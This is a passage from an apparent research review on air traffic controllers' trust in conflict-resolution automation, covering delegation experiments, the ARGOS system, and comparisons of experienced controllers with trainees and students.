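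The experiment also showed a risk of delegating many flights. Controllers paid less attention to the delegated aircraft, which were blue on the display, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller did not notice a mixed conflict until a short-term alert sounded, and explained that the delegated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". The controllers resolved any other mixed conflicts in good time.

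Six volunteers from a centre developing this kind of automation may not be typical of controllers elsewhere. Each saw only one set of suggestions, so the experiment cannot show which set was best. The simulation had no wind, emergencies or pilot requests, and pilots obeyed instantly. Controllers might delegate fewer flights when traffic is less predictable.

Before the run, the controllers had also said which tasks they would give up if automation handled certain tasks for all flights instead of all tasks for certain flights. They mostly wanted to keep urgent, short-term actions and were willing to share or give up routine work and longer-term planning. Transferring flights to the next sector was a natural first task to automate, but they wanted to be able to reject an automatic transfer or make one early.

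### Fourteen controllers with a fixed division

The six controllers had freely ignored the suggestions, so de Rooij gave controllers no choice in the later validation experiment. Fourteen Maastricht controllers worked the same 25 minutes of traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg twice. All were licensed for that airspace and had between 6 and 33 years of experience. The traffic came from radar recordings of 88 flights on one day in September 2023. In both runs the software handled about half the flights, and the controllers could not take any of those back.

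Only the rule for dividing the flights changed between the runs. Under the flow-based rule, the software handled flights that would change level by less than 5,000 feet, plus arrivals at and departures from Amsterdam. Under the interaction-based rule, de Rooij simulated every flight's likely path and looked for pairs that would come within 10 miles of each other. Both aircraft in such a pair went to either the software or the controller, which should have made mixed conflicts rarer. Seven controllers started with each rule, so that practice would not favour either rule.

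The software could now give directs, accept flights, transfer them to the next sector, and warn controllers about mixed conflicts up to eight minutes ahead. It still could not assign headings, and controllers still had to resolve mixed conflicts, now only by moving their own aircraft.

| | Flow-based rule | Interaction-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alerts, all controllers | 8 | 0 |
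| Level instructions given by each controller, average | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who disliked the rule "a great deal" | 5 | 0 |

The alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about two minutes from losing separation, affected eight controllers. Most came from one situation, in which the software descended Amsterdam arrivals later than a controller would have and left them in the way of a westbound flight. The other six controllers had acted early to avoid the problem. The zero in the interaction-based column is therefore encouraging, but it comes largely from avoiding this one situation in one traffic sample.

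Controllers checked the distance between about 18 pairs of aircraft per run under either rule. With the interaction-based rule, significantly fewer of these were mixed pairs and more were pairs of their own flights. Nine of the fourteen controllers preferred this rule, two preferred the flow-based rule and three had no preference. Controllers gave more level instructions under the interaction-based rule, so they do not seem to have preferred it because it meant less work. They may have minded extra instructions less than having to work around aircraft they could not move.

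Keeping flights had a small drawback in distance flown. Counting each flight once per controller, the software handled 560 flights under one rule that controllers handled under the other. Of these, 109 flew at least half a mile further under the controller, and 18 flew at least that much further under the software. One reason is that the software turned some aircraft towards their exit points earlier. But the comparison overstates the software's advantage, because some of the extra distance came from controllers steering around the software's late descents.

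After both runs, the controllers rated their trust in the automation once, on a questionnaire. One reported none, five a little, five a moderate amount, two a lot and one a great deal. These ratings may hide differences between kinds of conflict, since one controller reported "a lot of trust in the automation between the blue flights" but less when an automated flight conflicted with one of the controller's own.

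The controllers had no choice about delegation, so the experiment did not measure their willingness to delegate. When de Rooij asked how they would divide the flights themselves, thirteen of the fourteen agreed that automation could handle conflict-free flights that need no planned action. The other controller rejected working live traffic alongside artificial intelligence. Six controllers suggested limiting level changes for automated flights to 2,000 feet or less, far stricter than the flow-based rule's 5,000 feet. Almost all the controllers in de Rooij's experiments also wanted to be able to take over any flight.

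### Handing a flight back and forth

If controllers can take flights back, a system needs a way of doing it. Hunger and Theis (2025), in *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*, report on a German Aerospace Center workshop in autumn 2024, where seven working controllers from Germany and Austria tried out a prototype. It had four kinds of transfer:

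| Transfer | Who starts it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Controller | The software takes the flight, if it can handle it |
| Cancel delegation | Controller | The controller gets the flight back immediately |
| Redelegation | Software | The controller gets the flight back, often with little time to spare |
| Request delegation | Software | The software offers to take a flight, and the controller decides |

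Six of the seven said they would delegate routine tasks that the software could handle. Six would also delegate an aircraft that was only passing through, once they had resolved its conflict, which is close to what the Maastricht controllers did. Only one would delegate when overloaded, although reducing workload is one of the main reasons for building such systems. Hunger and Theis do not explain this answer. Perhaps an overloaded controller has no attention to spare for deciding which flights are safe to hand over, in which case controllers would have to delegate before the traffic builds up.

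All seven controllers expected the software to hand back emergencies and conflicts it had difficulty solving. Five expected the same for mixed conflicts and for aircraft affected by weather. This limit on delegation is reasonable, but it means that controllers would receive the hardest conflicts late, and those conflicts would involve aircraft they had stopped watching. Some controllers noticed only after looking closely at the display that the prototype had handed a flight back.

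Six of the seven controllers wanted the software to offer to take a flight whenever it could handle one, so they were open to frequent delegation as long as they made the final decision. All seven wanted to be able to take a flight back without first having to read any information.

The workshop measured usability rather than trust. The controllers' average scores on the practical items, such as whether the system was easy or supportive, ranged from 1.4 to 1.9, where anything above 0.8 counts as positive. Hunger and Theis conclude that this proves the process is user-friendly. That claim is too strong for a sample of seven, and some controllers said in interviews that the learning curve was steep and the design was not intuitive. The software did not control any traffic. The researchers had assigned the aircraft in advance and written short scenarios around each transfer, so the answers show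 only what controllers thought they would delegate.

### Automatic solutions with a veto

NASA tested delegation of individual conflicts in August 2012 (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, 2013). Five Federal Aviation Administration managers with current radar certification each controlled a simulated sector in the Cleveland area. After a day of training, they worked six 40-minute runs with about twice the normal traffic.

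The software displayed conflicts up to ten minutes before the loss of separation. In the last eight minutes, it could send a solution straight to the pilots if the solution stayed within limits such as a 60-degree turn or a level change of 2,200 feet. It left larger changes to the controller. If a conflict was still unresolved two minutes before the loss of separation, a separate emergency function could turn an aircraft. Controllers could block automatic instructions to any aircraft by entering "NU", for "no uplinks", and could remove the block later.

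Delegation was the default, and controllers had to act to prevent it. They issued 100 blocks, nearly always on both aircraft in a conflict, and each block lasted just under two minutes on average. The software sent 288 of the 558 conflict-related instructions without the controller's involvement. The runs contained only two minor losses of separation, and the researchers traced both to faults in the simulation, not to the controllers or the software.

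The five controllers used the same software very differently. The controller of sector 49 was the most passive, leaving the largest share of instructions to the automation, and never rated workload above 2 on a six-point scale. The controller of sector 38 was the most active, often gave instructions before the software had started on a conflict, and used the most blocks. This controller wrote in the questionnaire, "I don't always trust the solutions the computer comes up with".

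The two styles may reflect differences in trust, in the sectors, or in both. Sector 49 gave its controller the most time and space and had few climbing or descending aircraft, while sector 38 was the narrowest. Each controller worked only one sector, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the person from that of the traffic. Cabrall and colleagues therefore recommend rotating controllers between sectors in future studies.

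The controller of sector 59 criticised several of the automation's solutions but still mostly let it work. Aircraft took about as long to cross sector 59 as sector 38, so time pressure alone does not explain why their controllers behaved differently. The controller of sector 59 may have picked up a passive style from the controller of sector 49, who sat nearby.

Several controllers also disliked the emergency function because it could only turn aircraft. When one aircraft was climbing, they found it simpler to stop the climb, so they stepped in before the function could act. Like the Maastricht controllers who took over flights to give them a direct route, they were compensating for something the software could not do. They objected to this one function, but all five controllers still wanted humans and automation to share the work of detecting and resolving conflicts.

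### Keeping resolution but giving up detection

Tasks are sometimes harder to separate than flights. In May 2015, eight retired controllers took part in another NASA simulation, which Mercer, Gomez and colleagues reported in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*. In one condition, the controllers detected and resolved conflicts themselves. In the other, the software hid all the traffic until it detected a conflict, then showed the aircraft and left the controllers to resolve the conflict.

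The controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds of detection in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, but in 49% when the software had found it. In traffic 20% heavier than normal, the figures were 64% and 51%. Controllers who had been watching the traffic also tended to fit their solutions into a larger plan, and sometimes waited because a later instruction would work better.

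The experiment itself may have created part of the gap in speed. When controllers detected a conflict themselves, the clock started only when they pressed a key, so anyone who forgot to press it immediately looked faster than they were. When the traffic reappeared after a blackout, overlapping labels could slow controllers down, and no real system would black out the display like this. The result still gives controllers a reason to be careful about handing over detection, even to software they trust to do it perfectly, because watching the traffic helps them with the part of the job they keep.

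### How high trust and selective delegation fit together

Controllers at Brétigny described a minimum level of confidence for delegating, which can explain why a controller delegates some flights and keeps others. Suppose a controller requires 95% confidence before delegating a flight and has 20 flights in the sector. The controller is 98% confident that the automation can handle the 14 level flights and 85% confident that it can handle the six climbing ones. Average confidence is about 94%, just below the minimum, but the controller still delegates the 14 level flights, which are 70% of the total. Even an accurate overall rating would predict this controller's behaviour poorly.

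On this account, keeping the six climbing flights is good calibration if the automation is worse with them, and under-use if it would do at least as well as the controller. The Maastricht experiments do not show which it was, because the six controllers who were free to choose had limited software, while the fourteen with better software had no choice. A fairer test would let controllers choose what to delegate to software that can do everything they can.

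Even that test would not isolate trust completely. De Rooij points to earlier research in which people tended to keep interesting or challenging tasks for themselves even when automation might have done them better. A controller may keep a difficult climb because they enjoy it or want to stay in practice. The number of delegated flights would be the same if they kept it because they doubted the automation.

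### ARGOS

Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre plans to delegate whole flights in live traffic through a system called ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System). The aim is for the software to handle basic flights, such as those that cruise through at one level, while controllers concentrate on the complex ones. The centre intends to use three levels, which de Rooij's thesis sets out:

| Level | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
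|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and, for aircraft with data link, carries out approved plans | Approves or rejects each plan, or asks for a new one, and instructs the remaining aircraft |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls the other flights and can take individual ones back |
| 3 | Controls every flight and raises an alert when one is outside its limits | Monitors or takes over the flights in question |

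Level 1 relies on advisories, and the centre plans to introduce it gradually so that controllers come to trust the system before it controls flights. Approving good plans at level 1 may not fully prepare controllers for level 2 if their trust depends on the kind of flight and who controls it, as the comment about "blue flights" suggests. Neither Maastricht experiment tested level 2 as planned, because in one the six controllers assigned the flights themselves, and in the other the fourteen controllers could not take any back.

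Sources differ on how far along ARGOS is. Hunger and Theis wrote in 2025 that it was "at an early implementation stage in a constrained environment", which could mean it already controlled some live flights. De Rooij's 2025 thesis describes it as in development, and Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* calls it a vision of the centre's next system and lists what it "will be able" to do.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from counting individual features as ARGOS. According to de Rooij, Maastricht introduced the first element in 2020, when it began colour-coding occupied levels in the menus that controllers use to enter instructions. The second was LORD, which shows safe combinations of heading and level for the next eight minutes. Both are in daily use, but they only give controllers information.

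Recent contracts suggest that the rest is unfinished. In May 2026, Eurocontrol (2026) was looking for an interface programmer for the "ARGOS Project". On 23 July it signed a contract worth about €510,000 for a programmer to work on "ARGOS PROTO" (Eurocontrol, *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC*, 2026). The name suggests a prototype, but the contracts are not proof, because an organisation may go on hiring programmers after a system enters service. In late 2026, Maastricht controllers most likely use tools that came out of ARGOS but cannot yet delegate a live flight to it.

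## How qualified controllers and novices differ

Researchers often test conflict-resolution aids on students because qualified controllers are hard to recruit. Whether the results apply to controllers depends on how the two groups differ. Two simulator experiments compared the groups directly, and in both the students were more receptive to the aid. But participants could not delegate conflicts in either experiment, and only one experiment measured trust, using a single question.

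### Three retired controllers and two students

Borst and colleagues gave the solution space diagram, which marks safe and unsafe headings, to three retired en-route controllers and two aerospace engineering students from Delft who had never controlled traffic. All the aircraft flew at the same level in a square sector, and the simulation ran at four times normal speed. Each scenario contained one planned conflict. Participants had to keep the aircraft apart and steer each one towards its exit point, and they could choose which task to do first.

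The students reacted sooner to conflict warnings, usually resolved the conflict at once, and never lost separation. The controllers lost separation in half the scenarios. They disregarded the warnings and repeatedly steered aircraft onto headings the diagram marked red. One controller explained that they were certain the aircraft would stay separated because they had judged the distances against the scale of the display. The same controller created several conflicts beyond the planned ones.

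Students often changed an aircraft's heading and speed in a single command. The diagram makes this easy, but controllers rarely do it at work. Near the sector boundary, controllers turned aircraft parallel to each other, as they would in real life before agreeing a parallel handover with the next sector. This lowered their score, which the simulator calculated mainly from how accurately aircraft pointed at their exits. Two controllers said they had not noticed the score.

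In the debriefing, the controllers were generally sceptical about the diagram's accuracy and usefulness, although one called it "a new and intuitive approach". Borst and colleagues speculate that the controllers trusted the diagram less than the students did and used their own judgement instead, but acknowledge that their data cannot show whether this is true.

### Whether lower trust explains the result

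The controllers probably under-used the diagram. The simulation had no wind and aircraft always obeyed, so the red zones should have been accurate, and staying out of them would probably have prevented many losses of separation. Still, a red heading leads to a loss of separation only if the aircraft stays on it. A controller may put an aircraft on a red heading on purpose, planning to turn it again in a minute or two. In this simulator, five minutes of flight took 75 seconds, so a controller used to normal speed could easily have made the second turn too late.

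The controllers also had a lower-resolution screen than the students, which made it harder to judge distances and set headings precisely. Borst and colleagues consider this the probable cause of the lost separation. A coarse screen most affects people who judge distances by eye, so it helps explain why ignoring the diagram turned out so badly. It explains less convincingly why the controllers ignored the diagram.

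Another possible cause is familiarity, since both students had used the diagram before. The researchers also kept changing the simulator and its display between the students' trial and the controllers' later one, so the two groups used slightly different systems.

The experiment did not include a trust scale, and the behavioural records are a poor substitute. Controllers opened the diagram more often than students did, but this does not necessarily mean they relied on it more, because participants had to open it to give an instruction, whether or not they paid attention to the colours. Participants also received no advisories to accept or reject.

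Borst and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small. With only two students and three controllers, a test that ranked the participants could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. There are ten ways to choose which two of five people come top, so even if both students had outperformed all three controllers, that result would occur by chance one time in ten.

### Eleven qualified controllers and ten trainees

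*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, conducted at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The study was part of ARTIMATION, a European project on making automation more transparent to controllers. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the method section lists 11 experts and 10 students, and a later analysis confirms the method section's figures.

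Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. They averaged 15 years of operational experience. The students were trainee controllers about to leave the school for their first control centre, so they knew far more about the job than the two engineering students from Delft.

The aid found its solutions with a genetic algorithm. The software generates many sets of flight paths and scores each set on how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns they need. It keeps mostly the best sets, combines and alters them to produce new ones, and repeats the process. The participants saw the winning solution in one of three forms:

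- The "black box" showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas for paths that the algorithm had found to be safe and red areas for paths that led to conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution unfolding in a series of pictures, along with what the controller would have to do if they waited. Some storyboards also included a less efficient alternative.

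For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds. Next they drew the solution they would use themselves. They answered questions after each conflict and again after finishing with each display. The trainees gave higher ratings on every topic:

| What participants rated from 1 to 5 | p-value for the difference between groups |
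|---|---|
| Trust ("I felt confident when using the tool") | 0.009 |
| Acceptability (liking the display and wanting to use it) | below 0.001 |
| Ease of use | below 0.001 |
| Improvement in awareness of the situation | below 0.001 |
| Expected benefit to their work | below 0.001 |
| Understanding of the solution | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Trainees also agreed with the proposed solutions more often, most clearly when they saw the heat map.

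The "performance" results in this experiment are participants' opinions about whether the aid would make them faster or more accurate. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* and acknowledge that it did not measure speed, accuracy or errors. They confirmed that trainees were more willing to use the aid and expected more benefit from it. Expertise accounted for about 25% of the variation in willingness to use the aid, compared with 7% for the choice between the black box and the heat map.

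The two analyses gave opposite results about which display was better. In the 2024 analysis, participants found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map. In the 2026 analysis, participants were significantly more willing to use the aid with the heat map, although both results came from the same two questions. Cartocci and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and it is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which all eleven experts preferred the black box. The difference between experts and trainees is more reliable because it appeared in both analyses.

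### What the trainees' higher ratings mean

The study measured trust with a single questionnaire item, "I felt confident when using the tool", which can mean confidence in the aid's solutions or in one's own ability to operate it. The trainees found the aid easier to use, so they could have rated their confidence higher without trusting its solutions any more than the experts did.

The trainees may also have given higher ratings on every topic because they were more enthusiastic about new technology, or more eager to please researchers at their own school. Cartocci and colleagues also measured brain activity and found no significant difference between the groups in mental workload or in an index meant to capture acceptance. The groups could still differ in attitude, because these measures are indirect and the groups were small.

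Trust and liking did not always go together among the experts. The first nine took part in July 2022, and Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, published their average ratings:

| Display | "I felt confident when using the tool" | "I like the new decision support interface" |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.89 | 3.78 |
| Heat map | 3.22 | 2.67 |
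| Storyboard | 3.11 | 2.22 |

The experts liked the black box best but felt slightly less confident with it than with the other two. The differences in confidence are too small to show that explanations increased trust, but they suggest the experts preferred the black box for a reason other than confidence. In the interviews, the experts said it let them decide faster.

The interviews also showed that experts compared each advisory with their own solution and tended to assume that theirs was better. Trainees treated the two as equals and more often began to doubt their own solution when the aid proposed a different one. This openness is useful when the aid is right, but it could lead a trainee to abandon a good solution for a worse one. The experiment did not compare the quality of the participants' solutions with the aid's, so it does not show whether the experts under-used the aid, the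 trainees over-relied on it, or both.

### No comparison yet includes delegation

No published experiment appears to have let both qualified controllers and novices delegate conflicts and also measured their trust with a full trust scale. The Maastricht experiments on delegation, for example, involved only qualified controllers. The six who had a choice delegated enough flights to show that long experience does not stop controllers from relying on automation.

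Other research covers only novices. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a 16-week internship in which twelve student controllers completed a trust scale and answered questions about the traffic while they worked. In heavy traffic, those with lower trust in automation answered more accurately. The sample was small, and the students who trusted automation less may have been more skilled, but the result is a reason not to assume that students' higher trust is better.

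### Trust and self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that a person's choice between automation and manual control depends on self-confidence as well as trust. *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch its controls between manual and automatic. They generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and took manual control when the opposite was true.

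Here is how this could apply to a conflict between two aircraft:

| | Qualified controller | Trainee controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (0 to 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Confidence in resolving the conflict alone (0 to 100) | 90 | 50 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −20 | +20 |
| Predicted choice | Resolve it manually | Delegate it |

The controller and the novice trust the aid equally but behave differently. The controller's refusal does not reflect low trust, and raising that trust to 85 would not change the decision. The controller might use the aid for a complicated conflict between four aircraft, if their self-confidence in handling it were only 60. In Toulouse, most participants thought the aid was not useful for conflicts between two aircraft but could be for conflicts between three or more. That fits this account, although the reason may simply be that the aid saves more effort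 when a conflict is complicated.

Self-confidence can be poorly calibrated too. The retired controller who was certain that the aircraft would stay separated had probably developed that judgement at normal speed and on a familiar display. His or her judgement may have been excellent under those conditions but unreliable in the Delft simulator.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that a small body of research on automation that people can turn on and off supports the idea that trust and self-confidence together influence the decision to use it. The same research suggests that neither the difficulty of the task nor the accuracy of the automation affects that decision. This second finding is harder to reconcile with the behavior of the Maastricht controllers, who kept more of the flights that had to change level. They may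 have been more confident in themselves, or less confident in the software, with those flights.

Lee and Moray's plant is very different from air traffic control, and neither experiment comparing controllers with students measured self-confidence. A researcher using the original SATI questionnaire could easily account for it by subtracting controllers' trust in themselves from their trust in the tool.

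### Working routines

Experienced controllers have routines that students lack, and an aid may not fit those routines. Controllers in the Delft simulator hardly ever combined heading and speed changes, probably because such instructions are rare in real air traffic control. In Toulouse, participants found the black box the least disruptive display because it resembled tools that controllers already use. A controller could reject a display or manoeuvre because it is unfamiliar, even while believing that the software's calculations are correct.

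Some routines are deliberate safety measures. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. Training taught them never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. When in doubt, they checked one tool against another, and they learned from experience and from colleagues when a tool was likely to mislead them. A controller who double-checks every advisory may be following this rule rather than expressing distrust. University students have not had that training, so they might accept the same advisory faster even if they didn't trust it more.

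### Experience of faulty tools

Controllers may also bring expectations from older tools. One controller quoted in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, recalled a tool that flagged potential conflicts, at least half of which "were never conflicts". Controllers had to become good at picking out the real ones.

Someone who has spent years doing this might disregard a red warning on a new display before learning how accurate it is. That could explain the retired controllers' behaviour, but Borst and colleagues do not report which tools the three had used in their careers. If past tools are the cause, the controllers' trust should start low and rise as the new aid proves reliable. A single short session, like those in Delft and Toulouse, would mostly measure this low initial trust. The experts in Toulouse had limited training with the aid, and some said they needed more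 before they could trust it.

### Age

The youngest expert in Toulouse was 34 and the oldest trainee was 26, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of experience from those of age. A comparison between retired controllers and university students has the same problem. Older controllers may rely more on experience to compensate for slower reactions or weaker memory, so they might lose more when a new system makes part of that experience obsolete. Younger people may also be more used to frequent software changes, whatever their profession.

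Eurocontrol's *Age, Experience and Automation in European Air Traffic Control* (2004) reports a survey of 1,079 controllers, conducted as part of the same SHAPE project that produced SATI. The questionnaire covered changes of system, retraining, and the effects of age and experience on the job. It also covered previous work, part-time hours and workload, which could otherwise distort comparisons between age groups.

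A sample of this size is much better for studying age than a simulator experiment with a dozen people. But it includes only controllers, so it cannot be used to compare them with novices. The data also come from the controllers' own perceptions, and an older controller who reports difficulty with new systems in general might still use a particular aid well.

### What results from students can show

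*Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which sixteen aerospace engineering students learned to resolve conflicts over two days. The solution space diagram's designers chose students because they had no strategies of their own. Half practised with the diagram and half without it, and then both groups used an ordinary radar display. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

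The students who practised with the diagram followed it closely, steering aircraft just outside the marked zones, whereas the retired controllers had steered into them. When the students lost the diagram, they tended to turn aircraft back towards their exits too early and then had to correct the turns. Their strategy came partly from the display, so it is weak evidence of how the display would affect someone who already had a strategy. The students also had only about three hours of training, whereas a trainee controller may need up to four years.

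Experiments with university students are still useful for finding faults in the software and checking whether people can learn to read a display. Researchers can also use them to test general ideas about trust, such as whether it falls after an error, before recruiting controllers. But these experiments cannot show how many advisories controllers would accept or which manoeuvres they would find unacceptable.

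Results from comparing displays with trainees may not carry over to qualified controllers. In the 2024 analysis of the Toulouse experiment, the experts found the black box significantly more acceptable than the other displays, while the trainees showed no significant preference. However, the 2026 analysis found no significant evidence that the choice between the black box and the heat map affected the two groups differently, so this contrast should be treated with some caution.

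Trainee controllers near the end of their course are a better substitute for qualified controllers than university students are, because they have learned the procedures and practised in realistic simulators. They still lack years of responsibility for live traffic, which may be what makes an experienced controller cautious.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would include university students, trainee controllers, newly licensed controllers and controllers with long experience. Cartocci and colleagues regret having no early-career participants, who would have shown whether attitudes change gradually or soon after qualification. To separate age from experience, some of the trainees should be as old as some of the qualified controllers.

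Everyone would use the same screens and software version, and practise until they reached the same standard. Nobody would have used the aid before. The simulation would run at normal speed and allow changes of level, so experienced controllers could use their usual methods.

The aid would give a known mix of good and bad advisories. For each conflict, participants could accept the advisory, reject it, or delegate the conflict and take it back later. For a random subset of conflicts, they would draw their own solution before seeing the aid's. Participants in Toulouse drew theirs afterwards, when the advisory could already have influenced them. The new study would not ask for a drawing every time, because people may defend a solution once they have committed to it.

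Participants would complete a trust scale before using the aid, after training and at the end. They would also rate their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves for each kind of conflict. Different causes should then produce different results:

| Main cause of lower reliance among controllers | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lower trust in this aid | Controllers rate the aid lower than novices do after seeing the same performance, and this accounts for most of the difference in reliance |
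| Higher self-confidence | Controllers trust the aid about as much as novices do but keep the conflicts they feel sure of resolving |
| Working routines | Controllers accept familiar manoeuvres and reject equally good unfamiliar ones |
| Experience of faulty tools | Controllers start with lower trust, and the gap narrows as the aid proves reliable |
| Age | Older people rely on the aid less than younger people with similar experience |

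Several of these causes could operate at once, so the experiment would need many participants. With 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, the smallest difference it would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with the same probability would take 26 people per group, and detecting 0.5 would take 64. None of the Maastricht, NASA or Toulouse experiments had as many as 26 qualified controllers. Having each person handle many conflicts would make the measurements more precise but would not make up for having few controllers.

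## Does limited understanding of the tool explain under-use?

Research only partly supports the assumption, common among designers, that controllers reject an aid because they do not understand it and that better training or a clearer display would increase its use. Learning where an aid is reliable seems to help people use it well. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, suggests that controllers may doubt an aid's solutions because most aids list them as text without justifying them. However, displays that show more about a particular advisory have not made people noticeably more likely to accept it.

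### Three predictions

If limited understanding causes under-use, the following should be true:

1. People who know less about what an aid can do use it less than people who know more.
2. Teaching people about the aid increases their use of it.
3. The increase comes where the aid performs well. Where it performs badly, use stays low or falls.

The third prediction distinguishes understanding an aid from trusting it more. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, used an aid that was very reliable at detecting conflicts in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. A controller who understood this aid would rely on it in normal traffic and check it more carefully when aircraft might deviate, whereas one who had simply become more trusting would rely on it more in both cases.

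In an invented example, an aid gives good advisories for 80 conflicts between level aircraft and bad ones for 20 conflicts that involve a climbing aircraft. At first, the controller accepts half of each kind.

| | Good advisories accepted, of 80 | Bad advisories accepted, of 20 | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| After learning where the aid is reliable | 72 | 2 | 74 |
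| After a course that only builds trust | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The course that only builds trust raises acceptance more than the course that teaches where the aid is reliable, but it leaves the controller with 32 errors (16 good advisories rejected and 16 bad ones accepted) instead of 10. A study that reports only whether use went up therefore cannot show that people understood the aid better. Good training can even reduce use. If 80 of the advisories were bad and 20 were good, the controller who learned where the aid is reliable would accept 26 advisories, down from 50.

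### Two kinds of understanding

Knowing what an aid can do is different from knowing why it made a particular proposal. In the conflict between aircraft A and B, a controller might know that the aid is good at crossing conflicts but does not allow for wind, and still wonder why it proposed turning B 10 degrees left instead of slowing it down. The display could show that the turn gives 8.0 miles of separation, while slowing B by 40 knots gives only 5.4. That would explain the proposal, but a controller could not learn from those figures that the aid does not allow for wind.

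Researchers often call both of these "transparency". *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for revealing a system's internal processes, and uses "explainability" for making those processes and their results understandable. A display of a neural network's calculations would be transparent but useless to most controllers, whereas a message that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes explains a warning without revealing how the software produced it. In most of the experiments below, "transparency" refers more loosely to any display that shows more of what the aid is doing or why.

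### Relying on an unfamiliar aid

Controllers sometimes rely heavily on an aid they barely know, so the first prediction does not hold in general. After ten minutes of training, the six Maastricht controllers who could choose which flights to delegate reported very low trust in the software, but then delegated an average of 81% of their flights.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied a group that accepted advisories even more readily. The five experienced Swedish controllers were told only whether the advisories supposedly came from a human controller or from automation, and they accepted 19 of 20. One commented that they "had no reason to distrust them", and some said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

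Both groups were small, and nobody's safety was at stake. The Swedish controllers also knew that every advisory would resolve the conflict, so accepting one carried little risk. The results still show that people who know little about an aid may accept its proposals by default. In live traffic, the same habit could lead to over-reliance.

One earlier comparison fits the prediction better. The two Delft students already knew the solution space diagram and followed it more closely than the three retired controllers did, although the groups also differed in other ways. A better test would be to ask controllers factual questions about an aid's strengths and limits, then check whether those who score higher rely on it more.

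### Teaching people when to rely on an aid

The most informative training experiment involved a related task, traffic flow management, which means balancing traffic against available capacity. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 volunteers with no experience of this work to reroute aircraft around severe weather. The volunteers had to find the best of six routes for each aircraft, considering the weather, delay, and congestion in their own and neighbouring airspace. In most scenarios, a tool recommended one or more routes.

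All the volunteers learned and practised the task. Half also learned how the tool generated its recommendations and when these would be reliable. The researchers then varied the tool's reliability, the number of recommendations and the workload, which they raised by adding two tasks.

The extra training was about the tool, so it unsurprisingly made no difference when people worked without it. With the tool, the trained group chose better routes when the workload was high. The two groups did about equally well when it was low, probably because everyone had time to compare the routes themselves. Knowing when to trust a tool may therefore matter most when people are too busy to check its advice.

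This result gives some support to the third prediction, but the route scores do not show how the trained group improved. They may have followed more good recommendations, rejected more bad ones, or both. If they only rejected more bad ones, the training corrected over-reliance, and the result is not evidence about under-use. Each group had only eight people, and none of them had to keep aircraft apart.

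Higham, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Training Air Traffic Controller Trust in Automation Within a NextGen Environment*, studied controllers' work after a course on trusting automated tools. (NextGen is the US programme to modernise air traffic control.) Participants reported a lower workload but less awareness of the situation when all the aircraft were compatible with the tools. This finding compares types of traffic, not people with and without the course, so it does not show that the course increased use of the tools.

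Miramontes and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that students they had trained to trust automation managed traffic more efficiently early on. This benefit does not show that the students relied on the automation more. Such training may also persuade people to trust a tool without teaching them where it fails.

Research outside air traffic control gives more support to teaching people about a tool's limits. Westin cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted and relied on a target-detection aid more when they knew why it might make mistakes. Westin also describes experiments by Helldin in which drivers took over faster and more appropriately when their car reached its limits if they could see how well it could drive itself at that moment. Air-defence operators who saw how uncertain a system was became more cautious when identifying targets, although workload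 and decision times increased in the same series of experiments.

Information about an aid's limits can therefore increase reliance in one setting and reduce it in another. This is consistent with the third prediction, but findings from target-detection aids and self-driving cars are a poor guide to how much training would change a controller's behaviour.

### Nine trainees and two displays

Westin, Borst and Hilburn also tested whether a more informative display would make controllers accept more advisories. Nine Swedish trainee controllers, aged 24 to 29, took part. They had completed their basic training and were starting on-the-job training. They worked a simulated sector at twice normal speed, with no wind and every aircraft at the same level.

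In the test conflict, two aircraft flew on crossing tracks at 260 knots and would lose separation after 104 seconds unless the trainee acted. An advisory appeared in the solution space diagram with a beep, and the trainee had 30 seconds to rate their agreement with it and then accept or reject it.

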